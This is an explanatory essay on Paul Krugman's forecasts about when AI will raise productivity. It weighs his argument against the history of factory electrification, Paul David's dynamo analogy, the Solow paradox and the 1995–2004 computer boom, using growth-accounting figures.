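# Paul Krugman on AI, electrification and the Solow paradox

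## Krugman's argument and its terms

Since 2023 the American economist Paul Krugman has asked how large the economic effect of artificial intelligence will be and how soon it will come. Krugman became a New York Times columnist in 2000 and won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2008 for his work on international trade and economic geography. He is now a professor at the City University of New York and writes a newsletter on Substack.

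Krugman looks for an answer in the history of two earlier technologies. Electric power took decades to raise factory output. Computers were also slow to raise productivity and, by his reckoning, did so for only about ten years.

### The terms

Most of the argument is about productivity, which economists measure in more than one way. RAND, the American policy research organisation, defines productivity as the ratio of output to the inputs that go into it. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs, capital as well as labour, and economists often use it as a measure of technical progress. Labour productivity can rise while TFP stays the same. If a firm buys a lot of new machines for the same workforce, its output per hour will usually rise, but its TFP will rise only if output grows by more than the extra machines would lead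 one to expect.

A general-purpose technology, such as steam or electricity, is one that most industries use and that prompts further inventions. Economists shorten the term to GPT, which is unrelated to the GPT in ChatGPT. The payoff lag is the time between such a technology becoming usable and its effect appearing in productivity statistics.

A new technology can have either a level effect or a growth effect on productivity. Suppose an economy produces $100 of output per hour, and labour productivity grows by 1.5 per cent a year. After thirty years it will produce about $156 per hour. Now suppose a new technology adds one percentage point to annual growth. If the extra point lasts ten years and then disappears, the technology has a level effect. Output per hour after thirty years is about $172, some 10 per cent more than without the technology, and it stays 10 per cent higher from then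 on. If the extra point never disappears, the technology has a growth effect. Output per hour reaches about $210 after thirty years, and the gap keeps widening. Growth is the same in both cases for the first ten years, so nobody living through that decade could tell from the growth figures which effect the technology was having.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb as their example of a level effect. Growth rose while people were still buying bulbs, and the effect faded once everyone had them. In the journal version, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), they say two kinds of innovation have long-lasting effects on growth: general-purpose technologies, and inventions that improve the process of inventing. If they are right, how long AI raises growth depends heavily on which kind of innovation it is. But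 classifying AI as a general-purpose technology would not be enough to show that its effect will last, because economists routinely classify the computer as one too, and on Krugman's account the growth it brought was over in a decade.

### The column of March 2023

Krugman (2023) gave his first answer in *A.I. May Change Everything, but Probably Not Too Quickly*, published in the New York Times on 31 March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. The Oman Observer reprinted the column a few days later. He wrote that language models had shocked many people, himself included, by how human they sounded, and that they or their descendants would probably take over a significant number of tasks. He said that "nobody really knows" how large the economic effect will be, but he was more willing to commit himself on its timing because he thought history offered some guidance.

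Krugman started with computing power. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, had predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, and for half a century it did. At that pace, the number grows about a thousandfold in twenty years. Yet for at least two decades, according to Krugman, America "suffered from a protracted productivity slowdown" (quoted in Taylor, 2023, *Nobel laureate Paul Krugman dampens expectations over A.I. like ChatGPT*). Economists call this the Solow paradox, after Robert Solow's 1987 remark that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

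Krugman took his explanation from one of his favourite economics papers, "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990) by the economic historian Paul David. Electric motors became widely available in the 1890s, but manufacturers had built their factories around steam engines, and it took them until after the First World War to redesign the buildings and get the large gains. Gains from a new technology are delayed because firms still have to work out what to do with it once they have it.

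Computers then followed the same course, much as David had in effect predicted. In the 1990s offices gave up filing cabinets and secretaries taking dictation, and the productivity gains finally came. Krugman added that the gains took about as long to arrive as they had with electricity. The dates he gives roughly support this, since both lags lasted about a quarter of a century, from the 1890s to about 1920 for electricity and from Intel's 1971 microprocessor to the mid-1990s for computers.

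Krugman followed this story about patience with what he called "puzzles". The computer boom, the rise in US productivity growth that began around 1995, lasted only about a decade. Even at its best, productivity grew no faster than it had in the generation after the Second World War, when no radically new technology seemed to be behind the growth. Krugman cited the management writer Peter Drucker, who published a book called *The Age of Discontinuity* in 1969. The title implies that the years before it had been an age of continuity, and Krugman agreed, because America had become vastly richer while the basic outlines of its economy hardly changed. It did this largely by using technologies that had been around for decades, such as the internal combustion engine.

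Krugman concluded from the post-war boom that we should be more sceptical about using recent technology to predict growth at all. Someone who looked only at the new inventions of the 1940s would not have predicted the boom, and someone who did the same in the 1970s would have predicted a boom that didn't come for twenty years. This conclusion is awkward for the column, which then makes a forecast. Whether the post-war boom also counts against the electrification story isn't obvious. If it came from putting the internal combustion engine to use, it could be another late payoff, with an even longer lag.

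Krugman forecast that ChatGPT and its successors are "probably an economic story for the 2030s, not for the next few years". He also made a slightly narrower forecast, quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *Paul Krugman on AI*, that language models "in their current form" should not change economic projections for the next year and probably should not change them much for the next decade, which ends in 2033. Because this forecast covers only the models of March 2023, which are long out of date, later models could change those projections without proving it wrong. The forecast about the 2030s is not limited in this way, since it also covers "whatever follows".

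Krugman also thought the long-run prospects for growth looked better than they had before computers could imitate people so well. Taylor reports that he even scolded people who predict both radical growth from AI and a fiscal crisis unless America makes drastic cuts to Medicare and Social Security, since growth on that scale would bring in the taxes to pay for both programs.

Krugman's forecast of the 2030s is, if anything, early by the electrification analogy, since a quarter of a century after the release of ChatGPT is the late 2040s. The analogy gives the 2030s only if the clock starts well before ChatGPT or firms reorganise faster this time. Krugman argues for neither in the column, so his forecast looks more like a judgment informed by the analogy than a calculation from it.

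### Late, and perhaps disappointing

Krugman argued in that column that the payoff from AI will come late. He also made a separate claim, that the payoff may disappoint by being small or by ending soon. He was clearly thinking about the second claim at the time, since within days he published another column, titled "The Internet Was an Economic Disappointment".

The claim that AI's gains will come late is independent of the claim that they will be disappointing. The first rests on how slowly factories and offices are redesigned, which doesn't determine how large the gains will eventually be. The second rests on what happened to productivity growth during and after the computer boom, and someone could accept all of that evidence and still expect AI's gains to arrive next year. The history of electrification supports only the first claim, while the history of the computer supports both.

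Evidence against one claim therefore doesn't refute the other. If American productivity surged in 2027 because of AI, Krugman would have been wrong about the date, but the surge might still be over by 2037. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) takes roughly this position. It suggests that because computing took less time to raise productivity than steam had, AI may have an effect sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did, though not necessarily on the scale of the most optimistic projections.

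### How the emphasis moved

Krugman returned to the subject in October 2023, in *Will A.I. transform the economy, and if so, how?*, and again in 2026, in the long explanatory essays he calls primers. In *The Economics of Technological Change* (1 March 2026), he cautioned that an overview of earlier technologies gives context for any scenario about AI but "can't tell us what will happen next".

The primer of 7 June shows the larger change. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) concedes that it is somewhat odd to look to history for the effects of an unprecedented technology, but he does so because history may at least rhyme. He says several smart writers, including Azeem Azhar and John Burn-Murdoch, have been "leaning hard" on electrification. He calls it a good example because it helped economists understand and predict the delayed payoff from computers. But he thinks the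 post-war boom and the "disappointingly early petering out" of the computer boom deserve "equal weight".

Krugman's 2023 column already discussed the postwar boom and the IT disappointment, but as puzzles left over after the main story. The primer gives each its own heading, "The mystery of the great Post-war boom" and "The IT disappointment: Only 10 years of productivity payoff?", with the Solow paradox between them. Electrification has no heading. Krugman has not withdrawn his claim that the payoff will be late, but he now gives at least as much space to the possibility that it will disappoint.

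### What Azhar and Burn-Murdoch do with electrification

Eleven days before the primer came out, *Why AI isn’t showing up on your bottom line* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) used electrification to explain why companies were getting so little from AI. Azhar, who runs the widely read technology newsletter Exponential View, had spoken to an executive with about a thousand engineers, nearly all of them using Anthropic's Claude Code. The executive told him that everyone was producing more but that "one plus one plus one plus one equals one-and-a-half". Only 27 per cent of executives said AI had met their expectations for return on investment.

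In the essay, Azhar and Warren argue that factories adopted electricity in three stages and that firms are repeating them with AI. In the first stage, light bulbs made the factory floor brighter and safer but didn't change the work. Azhar and Warren compare this to the first use of ChatGPT, when people wrote their emails faster and the firm carried on as before. In the second stage, called "group drive", one electric motor powered a cluster of machines through a shared shaft. This saved money and was popular partly because owners could keep their existing layouts. In the third stage, owners redesigned the whole factory. In his notes to the podcast version of *Why AI isn’t showing up on your bottom line*, Azhar calls the AI equivalent the "autonomous company", and he puts most firms at the light-bulb stage, buying Copilot licences instead of rethinking the business.

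The essay also borrows the idea of a productivity J-curve from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Measured productivity falls at first and rises later, because firms put effort into reorganising and the statistics don't count that effort as output.

Azhar is more optimistic about timing than this history would suggest. In *Economy & Productivity*, a statement of his views for the executives he advises, he writes that electricity took thirty years to pay off in factories and that computers went from the mainframes of the 1960s to a productivity surge in the 1990s. On the same page he writes that every general-purpose technology looks transformative "by year ten", but both of his examples took longer. He accounts for the difference by claiming that AI is "compressing this timeline", though it cannot skip the reorganisation. His evidence for the faster pace is recent adoption and revenue figures,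 since the history he cites shows only the delay.

Relying on electrification alone has a further problem. An executive's poor returns may be normal at this stage, as the analogy implies, but returns would also be poor if the technology were never going to do much for the firm. The analogy cannot distinguish these cases while the lag lasts. We remember electricity as an example because it worked, which seems a good reason for Krugman to want the computer boom, with its early end, in the comparison as well.

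Burn-Murdoch is chief data reporter at the Financial Times, where he and the columnist Sarah O'Connor write *The AI Shift*, a newsletter about AI and work, according to InPublishing's *FT launches new weekly newsletter*. Krugman says Burn-Murdoch relies on electrification in the same way as Azhar. This doesn't necessarily mean Burn-Murdoch expects a long wait for productivity gains. The blurb for *Is AI (finally) making us more productive?*, a podcast episode with him and O'Connor, advertises "unmistakable signs that AI is boosting productivity", though the wording is the podcast's, not his.

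On 12 June, five days after the primer, Krugman told Azhar in *Talking With Azeem Azhar* (Krugman, 2026) that it was "feeling like a Solow moment". Azhar replied with Paul David's account of electrification, which built on an earlier survey by Warren Devine. In that account, firms first fit the new technology into their existing plant and processes, and the gains come only once they have written off the old capital and changed how they work. Earlier in the conversation, Azhar had said that the gains from electricity took thirty-five years to arrive, counting from Edison's Pearl Street generating station in New York, and that half of American companies had to electrify before productivity rose. He thought AI was a long way from that.

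Azhar also proposed firms that have used AI from the start as a modern counterpart to Highland Park, the plant where Ford rebuilt car production around electric power. By his figures, revenue per employee is about $400,000 at a company like McKinsey and close to $10 million at Anthropic. Krugman asked what the figures would be per dollar of capital. He pointed out that New Jersey's oil refineries also have enormous revenue per employee, because they are huge installations with hardly any workers. His question again turned on the difference between labour productivity and TFP, and Azhar had no figure that would answer it. Azhar said it was not yet known how much of Anthropic's capital went into developing the next model and how much into earning money from earlier ones.

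By November Krugman was drawing another lesson from the computer years. In *bubbel trubbel*, a conversation with the economists Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman, Krugman (2026) said he was "surprisingly uncertain" whether the investment in AI was a bubble. He found the valuations hard to understand because in the dot-com era the technology really was major, but "the big spenders didn't capture much of the gains". If AI follows that precedent, it could raise output a good deal and still be a poor investment for the companies now building the data centres.

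## Economic history: why electricity took decades to raise factory output

In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), Paul David tried to explain the Solow paradox by arguing that much the same had happened with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of the paper, David counted about twenty years from the first microprocessors to 1990, and about twenty from the first central power stations in 1881 to 1900. Someone in 1900 could rightly have complained of seeing dynamos everywhere but in the productivity statistics. Giving up on electricity would still have been a mistake, because factory productivity took off about twenty years later.

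In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) had already worked out the engineering side of the explanation from the trade journals and technical meetings of the time.

### The steam-powered mill

Until late in the nineteenth century, most factories ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned iron or steel "line shafts", usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. Owners stacked the work on several floors to keep the line shafts short, and the belts ran up through holes in the ceilings, which could also let fire spread between floors.

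The whole network turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use. According to estimates that Devine collected, turning the shafting alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a line shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room, and sometimes in the entire factory. A large plant also had thousands of drip oilers, which machine operators usually had to fill every day.

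### From one motor to a motor on every machine

American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else, an arrangement called electric line shaft drive. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a motor in the basement turned the shafts for 1,200 looms, using current from a dam upriver. The mill got cheap power from a distance, but the work on the factory floor didn't change. Azhar and Warren skip this stage in their account and go straight from light bulbs to group drive.

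Under group drive, which spread from the 1890s, each motor turned a short shaft for one cluster of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 shops, and managers could switch off any shop that wasn't working. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a product, so even a 25 per cent saving cut total costs by less than 1 per cent.

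Under unit drive, each machine had its own motor. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against this except for the largest machines, because each motor had to be big enough for its machine's heaviest load. Together the motors often needed five to seven times the capacity of a single motor driving the same group. But once the shafts were gone, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and move them when the work changed. Overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter. David added that owners could build sprawling single-storey plants instead of stacking floors, so materials could flow through more easily.

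Manufacturers found these gains far more important than the saving in power. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times the power of shafts and belts. In 1901 F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were early adopters describing their own success to fellow engineers, so the typical gain may well have been smaller.

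David and Devine differ a little on group drive. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, treats it as an addition to the old system that did not lead owners to reorganise their factories. Devine describes new factories of the 1890s designed around it, such as the Keating Wheel Company's plant in Middletown, Connecticut, which had shops in six wings that line shafts could hardly have reached. Both can be right, since David is mainly describing refitted old plants. If so, whether the building was new mattered at least as much as the kind of drive.

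### The halfway mark and the 1920s

Devine reports electric motors' share of the power capacity used to drive machinery, and takes his productivity figures from the economist John Kendrick. Both productivity columns below are indexes for American manufacturing, with 1879 set at 100.

| Year | Electric share of drive capacity | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
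| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Growth in manufacturing output per hour rose from a little over 1 per cent a year in the decade before 1919 to between 5 and 6 per cent a year in the 1920s. Manufacturers made 64 per cent more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5 per cent fewer hours of work and only 8 per cent more capital, so total factor productivity rose along with labour productivity.

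David tied this acceleration to the point at which electric motors passed half of factory drive capacity. He says it can be shown algebraically that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it is halfway adopted. Suppose, for example, that the new method costs $50 per unit and the old one $100. When adoption goes from 10 to 20 per cent of output, the average cost falls from $95 to $90, or by 5.3 per cent. When it goes from 50 to 60 per cent, the average falls from $75 to $70, or by 6.7 per cent. The same increase in adoption cuts the average cost by a larger percentage later on, and if adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, it also rises fastest around the halfway point.

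TFP growth in manufacturing was about five percentage points a year higher in 1919–29 than in 1909–19. David then compared industries and found that the growth of "secondary" motors, those that drove machines on the factory floor, could account statistically for about half of the increase. He put the rest down to other changes, such as continuous-process production and shift work.

Even the half that David attributed to motors may partly have had other causes. He wrote that the best electric factories appeared first in industries where demand was booming, because those industries were building new plants anyway. Some of their productivity growth could have come from new buildings and larger scale, but would appear in the comparison as an effect of motors.

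Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) give a further reason for caution in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*. They made new estimates of TFP for 38 sectors of the American economy, using better measures of workers' education than Kendrick had, and found that it grew by 1.3 per cent a year between 1899 and 1941, compared with his 1.7. Four clusters of technology, which the economist Robert Gordon calls the "great inventions", accounted for just under 40 per cent of that growth. Electricity is only one of the four, so its direct share must be smaller. The rest of the growth came from a wide range of sectors, including construction, farming and food.

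A general-purpose technology could also raise productivity in sectors far from where it started, which a count of direct contributions would miss. Bakker and colleagues tested for such spillovers with a regression like David's. With spillovers included, the four inventions together could explain up to 55 per cent of TFP growth in the 1930s, but they rejected the idea that spillovers from inventions such as electricity drove growth over the whole period. This finding is compatible with David's result, which covers manufacturing in one decade, but it makes electricity a poor guide to how much one technology can add to the growth of a whole economy.

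Krugman complained that the computer boom lasted only ten years, but the same Kendrick figures suggest that the surge from electricity also lasted only about a decade. From 1929 to 1953, output per hour in manufacturing grew by about 2 per cent a year, less than half the pace of the 1920s, although still faster than before 1919. The Depression and the Second World War make that figure hard to interpret. Still, the length of the two booms gives little reason to treat electricity as a more hopeful precedent than the computer.

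### Why it took so long

David's main reason for the delay is that the old plants still worked. An owner deciding whether to build a new factory has to compare its full cost with only the running cost of the old one, since the money spent on the old one is gone. In industries that were not expanding, it made sense to wait until the old building wore out. Ignorance of the technology doesn't explain the delay, since engineers were already making the case for unit drive around 1900.

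In the meantime, many owners added electric motors to their existing plants and kept the old engines and belts as idle capacity. This increased their capital but not their output, so measured productivity fell. This account only partly fits the fall in output per unit of capital from 1879 to 1919, because more than half of that fall had happened by 1899, when factories had hardly any electric motors.

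The price of power also held electrification back. By David's figures, the real price of electricity fell by only 1.3 per cent a year from 1892 to 1902. It then fell by 6.8 per cent a year over the next decade and 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920, as utilities built large power stations with steam turbines. Manufacturers generated the current for 64 per cent of their motor capacity themselves in 1909, but by 1919 they bought the current for 57 per cent of it from utilities. The price of power affected whether and when a firm switched to electricity, particularly a small firm that couldn't afford its own generators. This is consistent with Devine's finding that power was a tiny part of production costs, because the price had little to do with how much a firm gained once it had reorganised.

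Finally, architects and engineers had to learn how to design the new factories. They learned one site at a time, and only as fast as owners built. Factory-building firms were small and their skilled staff moved around, so competitors soon used what a firm had paid to learn. David thought this made learning slower than it should have been. Some utilities had a reason to pay for this learning themselves, because they sold the power. Devine mentions that in 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering and installation for free.

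Tool makers also had to adapt. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their products to unit drive, and machines designed specifically for it were probably not in wide use until after the First World War.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, present a general model of this kind of delay. The statistics leave out the effort that firms put into new processes, business models and skills, so measured productivity growth is too low while firms are making these investments and too high when the investments pay off.

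Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm moves 10 of them to redesigning the work, and for a year the other 90 make 90 units. All 100 are still on the payroll, so measured output per worker falls from 1.0 to 0.9. The next year the redesign is finished, and all 100 go back to production and make 120 units, which raises measured output per worker to 1.2. On a graph, this fall and rise looks roughly like a J.

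If the redesign counts as output, valued at the 10 units the firm gave up for it, productivity stays at 1.0 during the redesign and then rises by 20 per cent. The official figures would instead show a fall of 10 per cent followed by a rise of 33 per cent, so they exaggerate both the slump and the recovery. If the redesign had taken five years, the firm would have given up 50 units and needed two and a half years at the higher output to make up the loss.

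This correction is right only if the redesign was worth the work put into it. If the 10 workers had spent the year on a plan that failed, the measured fall would be the same, and counting their work as output would hide a real loss.

After adjusting for the unmeasured investment that goes with computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official figure. In their 2018 working paper, they had put the gap at 11.3 per cent for the end of 2004. By these estimates, the gap was still widening, so official statistics were still understating growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. For AI, they found effects in the 2018 paper that were "small but growing".

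The J-curve is separate from David's explanation and doesn't replace it, though people sometimes confuse the two. In the J-curve model, part of the slump exists only in the statistics, whereas much of the delay David described was real, because factories that hadn't reorganised were producing no more than before.

### Were computers like dynamos?

Jack Triplett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, argued in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1999) that computers and electricity were not comparable because their prices behaved so differently. He calculated that the price of computing power had fallen more than two thousandfold in about 45 years. The price of electricity did not fall nearly as much.

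He thought this changed the order in which people used each technology. Mills beside streams kept their water wheels because water power was cheaper. Electricity therefore went first to new uses, such as factories built away from water, and displaced the old methods only much later. Computers, however, became cheap so quickly that they displaced mechanical calculators early on. People also computerise their most valuable tasks first, so later uses tend to be worth less. If that is right, the best of the computer's gains may come early, and a long wait is no reason to expect a surge.

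David replied with other price figures. The price of computer services, which includes software as well as hardware, fell by 7.9 per cent a year between 1987 and 1993, while the price of electric power fell by 7.0 per cent a year between 1899 and 1948. He admitted that comparing six years with half a century was odd. But in the similarly early decade he chose for electricity, 1892 to 1902, the price fell by only 1.3 per cent a year, which helps Triplett's case. David had to cite the faster falls after 1902 to argue that the two technologies' prices fell at similar rates, and he claimed only that prices were not enough to dismiss the analogy.

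His better reply is that the pace depended on how hard it was to change everything else around the new technology. The history of the factory supports him. A mill owner in 1890 who ranked the possible uses of a motor by value would have put replacing the steam engine near the top, and would probably not have thought of rearranging the factory floor. Triplett's argument about declining value works for tasks that people already know they want to do, but less well when the largest gains come from reorganising the tasks.

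David also argued that computers had spread at almost exactly the same rate as secondary motors. Computers' share of the services that firms got from all equipment grew by 26.4 per cent a year from 1979 to 1997, and the corresponding share for secondary motors grew by 26.2 per cent a year from 1899 to 1914. However, the computer data ran only to 1992 and David extrapolated the rest, which makes the match less impressive.

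### David's own cautions

David warned against making much of such matches, which he thought were more likely coincidences than signs of the same mechanism. He used the analogy to argue that in 1990 it was too early to be disappointed in computers, which he said was "not at all the same thing as predicting" that a surge in productivity must come. He thought history could not show how fast computers would spread, because that would depend on what firms and governments decided to do. He had already called the transition "contingent" and "path-dependent" in an earlier version of the argument, *Computer And Dynamo* (1989).

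He also thought that computers might be harder to absorb than electric motors. The online summary of his 1990 paper lists several reasons, including the difficulty of designing good interfaces between people and machines and the time people lose sorting through too much information. The reason that seems most relevant to AI is that a firm's records and procedures don't wear out. A mill owner who put off rebuilding would eventually have to replace a decaying building, but a firm can keep outdated office procedures indefinitely. If so, reorganising offices could take longer than reorganising factories did.

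Electrification shows that a technology can work well and spread widely for years while productivity barely responds, because the large gains require a redesign that firms have good reasons to put off. This suggests checking whether firms are reorganising their work around AI.

But we cannot infer a standard lag between a new technology and its economic gains from one case, and even for electricity the lag depends on where we start counting. David counted about forty years from the first central power stations to the gains of the 1920s. Counting from the 1890s, as Krugman did, gives about twenty-five. Starting in 1901, when Crocker was already reporting large gains from electric drive, gives about twenty. The lag also depended on how long mill buildings lasted and how quickly utilities could make power cheap, and neither helps us predict how long an office will take to reorganise around AI.

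## Growth statistics: the Solow paradox and the computer boom

The Solow paradox began as an aside in *We'd Better Watch Out* (Solow, 1987), a review of *Manufacturing Matters* by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman that the New York Times Book Review printed in July 1987. Brynjolfsson, whom Solow mentored, remembers it as appearing in the New York Review of Books when he talks to Krugman in *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?* (Krugman, 2025). Cohen and Zysman believed that programmable automation had revolutionized manufacturing and that American industry had failed to exploit it. But they said they didn't need to show any break in productivity growth, because that would depend on how well firms used the machines. Solow called this a "cop-out". He thought that they, like everyone else, were embarrassed that productivity growth had slowed during the supposed revolution, even in Japan.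 Then he wrote: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

Solow was therefore pointing to a slowdown as well as the lack of a surge, and the two may have different causes. Computers could have been raising productivity while something else was lowering it. Triplett quotes the economist Zvi Griliches, who thought the slowdown was a real problem "but not a computer problem".

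The table gives American growth rates in per cent a year. The post-war figures are Triplett's, from official data published in 1998. The rest come from *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) and cover businesses outside farming. The last column is the paper's estimate of how many percentage points of labour productivity growth came from making and using information technology (IT).

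| Period | Labour productivity | TFP | Contribution of IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–73 | 2.9 | 1.9 | no estimate |
| 1974–95 | 1.56 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.06 | 1.62 | 1.50 |
| 2004–12 | 1.56 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The post-war row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Triplett's own figures for the years after 1973 were only 1.1 per cent for labour productivity and 0.2 per cent for TFP, and later revisions of the data probably explain most of the difference.

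### Why computers did not show up

Triplett reviewed seven explanations of the paradox. The simplest is that computing equipment was still a small part of the capital stock, about 2 per cent or less by value.

Growth accounting estimates what an input adds to growth by multiplying its share of total income by its own growth rate. If computers earn 1 per cent of all income and the stock of them grows by 25 per cent a year, they add only 0.25 percentage points to annual output growth. Oliner and Sichel (2000) found in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* that computer hardware had added about this much a year from 1974 to 1995. Triplett notes that even if computers had earned unusually high returns, they would have added at most about 0.4 points. Oliner and Sichel had already attributed the apparent puzzle to "unrealistic expectations" in 1994.

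Another explanation is that computers did raise output but statisticians failed to measure the increase. Banks and insurers, for example, used computers heavily, and their output is hard even to define. If statisticians had missed 10 per cent of output every year, their figures for the level of productivity would have been too low, but their growth rates would have been right. Mismeasurement can therefore explain slow growth only if the share they missed kept rising.

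The remaining major explanation is David's, that computers would raise productivity, but only after firms reorganised. The argument that computers were too small a share of capital also predicts a delay, but it implies that firms only had to buy more of them. If David was right, firms could have bought plenty of computers and still seen little gain until they reorganised.

### The boom and its end

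Both stories seemed to come true in the late 1990s. Business investment in computers, adjusted for inflation and quality, more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1999, and output per hour grew by about 2.75 per cent a year. Oliner and Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration to the use of IT and to more efficient production of computers. They had used essentially the same method in 1994 and found that computers mattered little, which makes their change of mind more persuasive.

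Byrne and colleagues, who include Oliner and Sichel, later credited IT with a smaller part of the whole boom. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.5 points in 1995, of which IT directly accounted for 0.73. Nearly all of the rest was faster TFP growth in industries that don't produce IT. Growth accounting cannot show what caused that. Some of it may well have come from firms that had finally reorganised around their computers, and Brynjolfsson gives much of the credit to the large software systems that companies began using to run their supply chains and customer records. If so, IT was behind most of the boom, though the growth accounts alone establish only about half.

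The method also assumes that firms earn a normal return on whatever they buy. Oliner and Sichel calculated that a personal computer had to earn 68 per cent of its value in 1997, because it lost 34 per cent through falling prices and about 30 per cent through depreciation, and its owner still needed a net return of about 4 per cent. They inferred this figure from the cost of owning a computer rather than observing it. If firms had wasted money on computers, growth accounting would still have shown a contribution from them.

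After 2004, labour productivity growth fell back to exactly its old rate. The financial crisis of 2008 came too late to have started the slowdown. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) found that growth had slowed in 28 of 30 countries, even when they excluded 2008 and 2009. They also cite Gilbert Cette, John Fernald and Benoît Mojon, who found in other data that the slowdowns began before the recession. The crisis may still have prolonged the slump by holding back investment.

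The cause of the boom's end is less clear. American companies moved much of their electronics manufacturing abroad, so the share of business output that came from making computers, chips and communication equipment fell by more than 70 per cent from its peak in 2000. But the largest loss was again in TFP outside the IT-producing industries, whose contribution dropped from 0.90 points a year to 0.06. Firms may have finished the reorganisation that computers made possible. Krugman suggested something similar to Brynjolfsson, citing what he admitted was a "stupid indicator", that office work in Dilbert cartoons from the early 1990s looks much as it did until a couple of years ago. Brynjolfsson replied that a lot of the change was "under the hood", and that online shopping was only now overtaking traditional shopping in many areas, 25 or 30 years after Amazon began.

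Byrne and colleagues thought in 2013 that the IT revolution was not over. Chips were still improving quickly, though official price indexes had probably not shown this. They projected labour productivity growth of about 1.8 per cent a year, or about 2.5 per cent if faster progress in IT spread to the rest of the economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put average growth from 2005 to 2016 at only 1.3 per cent, so any second wave of faster growth had yet to arrive.

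### What Krugman has made of the boom

In April 2023 Krugman compared growth rates of labour productivity and TFP over 25-year periods. He argued that a fundamental innovation should produce sustained growth in both, especially TFP. He found "no great productivity boom following the rise of the internet" and concluded that the sceptics had won the argument "hands down". He had in mind Robert Gordon, who argued in a 2016 book that recent inventions were much less fundamental than those of 1870 to 1940.

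This result depends heavily on the choice of 25-year periods. Using the rates in the table, and 1.4 per cent for the years after 2004 (Brynjolfsson's rough figure), labour productivity grew by about 1.7 per cent a year from 1973 to 1998 and 1.8 per cent from 1998 to 2023. The boom barely shows in these averages because three of its nine years fall in the earlier period and the other six are averaged with nineteen slow years. Krugman's comparison is a fair test of whether the internet had a growth effect, and it seems not to have had one. But the comparison is a poor way to look for a level effect, because a permanent gain of 12 per cent adds less than half a point a year when spread over 25 years.

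Krugman calculated that figure of about 12 per cent himself in October, by extending the 1973–95 productivity trend forward and measuring how far above it productivity was by the end of the boom. He was checking a forecast by Goldman Sachs, whose base case was that AI would add almost 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, or about 15 per cent in total. He thought 15 per cent was plausible because AI is "arguably an even more profound innovation" than the technologies behind the computer boom.

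Over ten years, a 12 per cent gain is 1.1 percentage points a year and a 15 per cent gain is 1.4, so Goldman expected AI to add about a quarter more than the computer boom did. The gap is smaller using Byrne and colleagues' figures, which show an extra 1.5 points a year for nine years, or about 14 per cent in total.

However, Krugman's comparison attributes the entire boom to IT. If we count only the 0.73 points a year that Byrne and colleagues trace directly to IT, computers raised productivity by about 7 per cent over nine years, and AI would have to do twice as much to reach 15 per cent. How reasonable 15 per cent looks therefore depends on why TFP grew faster in the rest of the economy, which nobody has settled.

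The calculation also doesn't show when the 15 per cent would arrive. A boom the size of the one that began in 1995 could start in 2040, and it would not ease government debt before then. Krugman nevertheless said that if the optimistic estimates were at all right, growth "over the next decade" would be much higher than the usual projection of 1.8 per cent, and debt would not be a big concern. This is hard to reconcile with his column of March 2023, in which he expected language models in their current form to change projections very little over roughly the same decade.

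In March 2025 Krugman told Brynjolfsson that around 1997 or 1998 economists were all saying that Paul David had been right. Krugman had expected "a much more sustained rise in productivity" than the one that followed. But at the end of the same conversation he used the computer boom to encourage Brynjolfsson, who had bet Gordon that productivity growth in the 2020s would significantly exceed official projections. Krugman recalled that in the mid-1990s other people had said a boom was already under way, but he had looked at the data and seen nothing. "I was totally wrong," he said, and history made him think Brynjolfsson was probably right.

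These uses of the boom are consistent. A gain of 12 per cent in a decade is large, and the country kept it after growth slowed. It disappoints only people who expected growth to continue at 3 per cent. The boom is a reason to take Goldman's number seriously and a reason not to extend it into a second decade.

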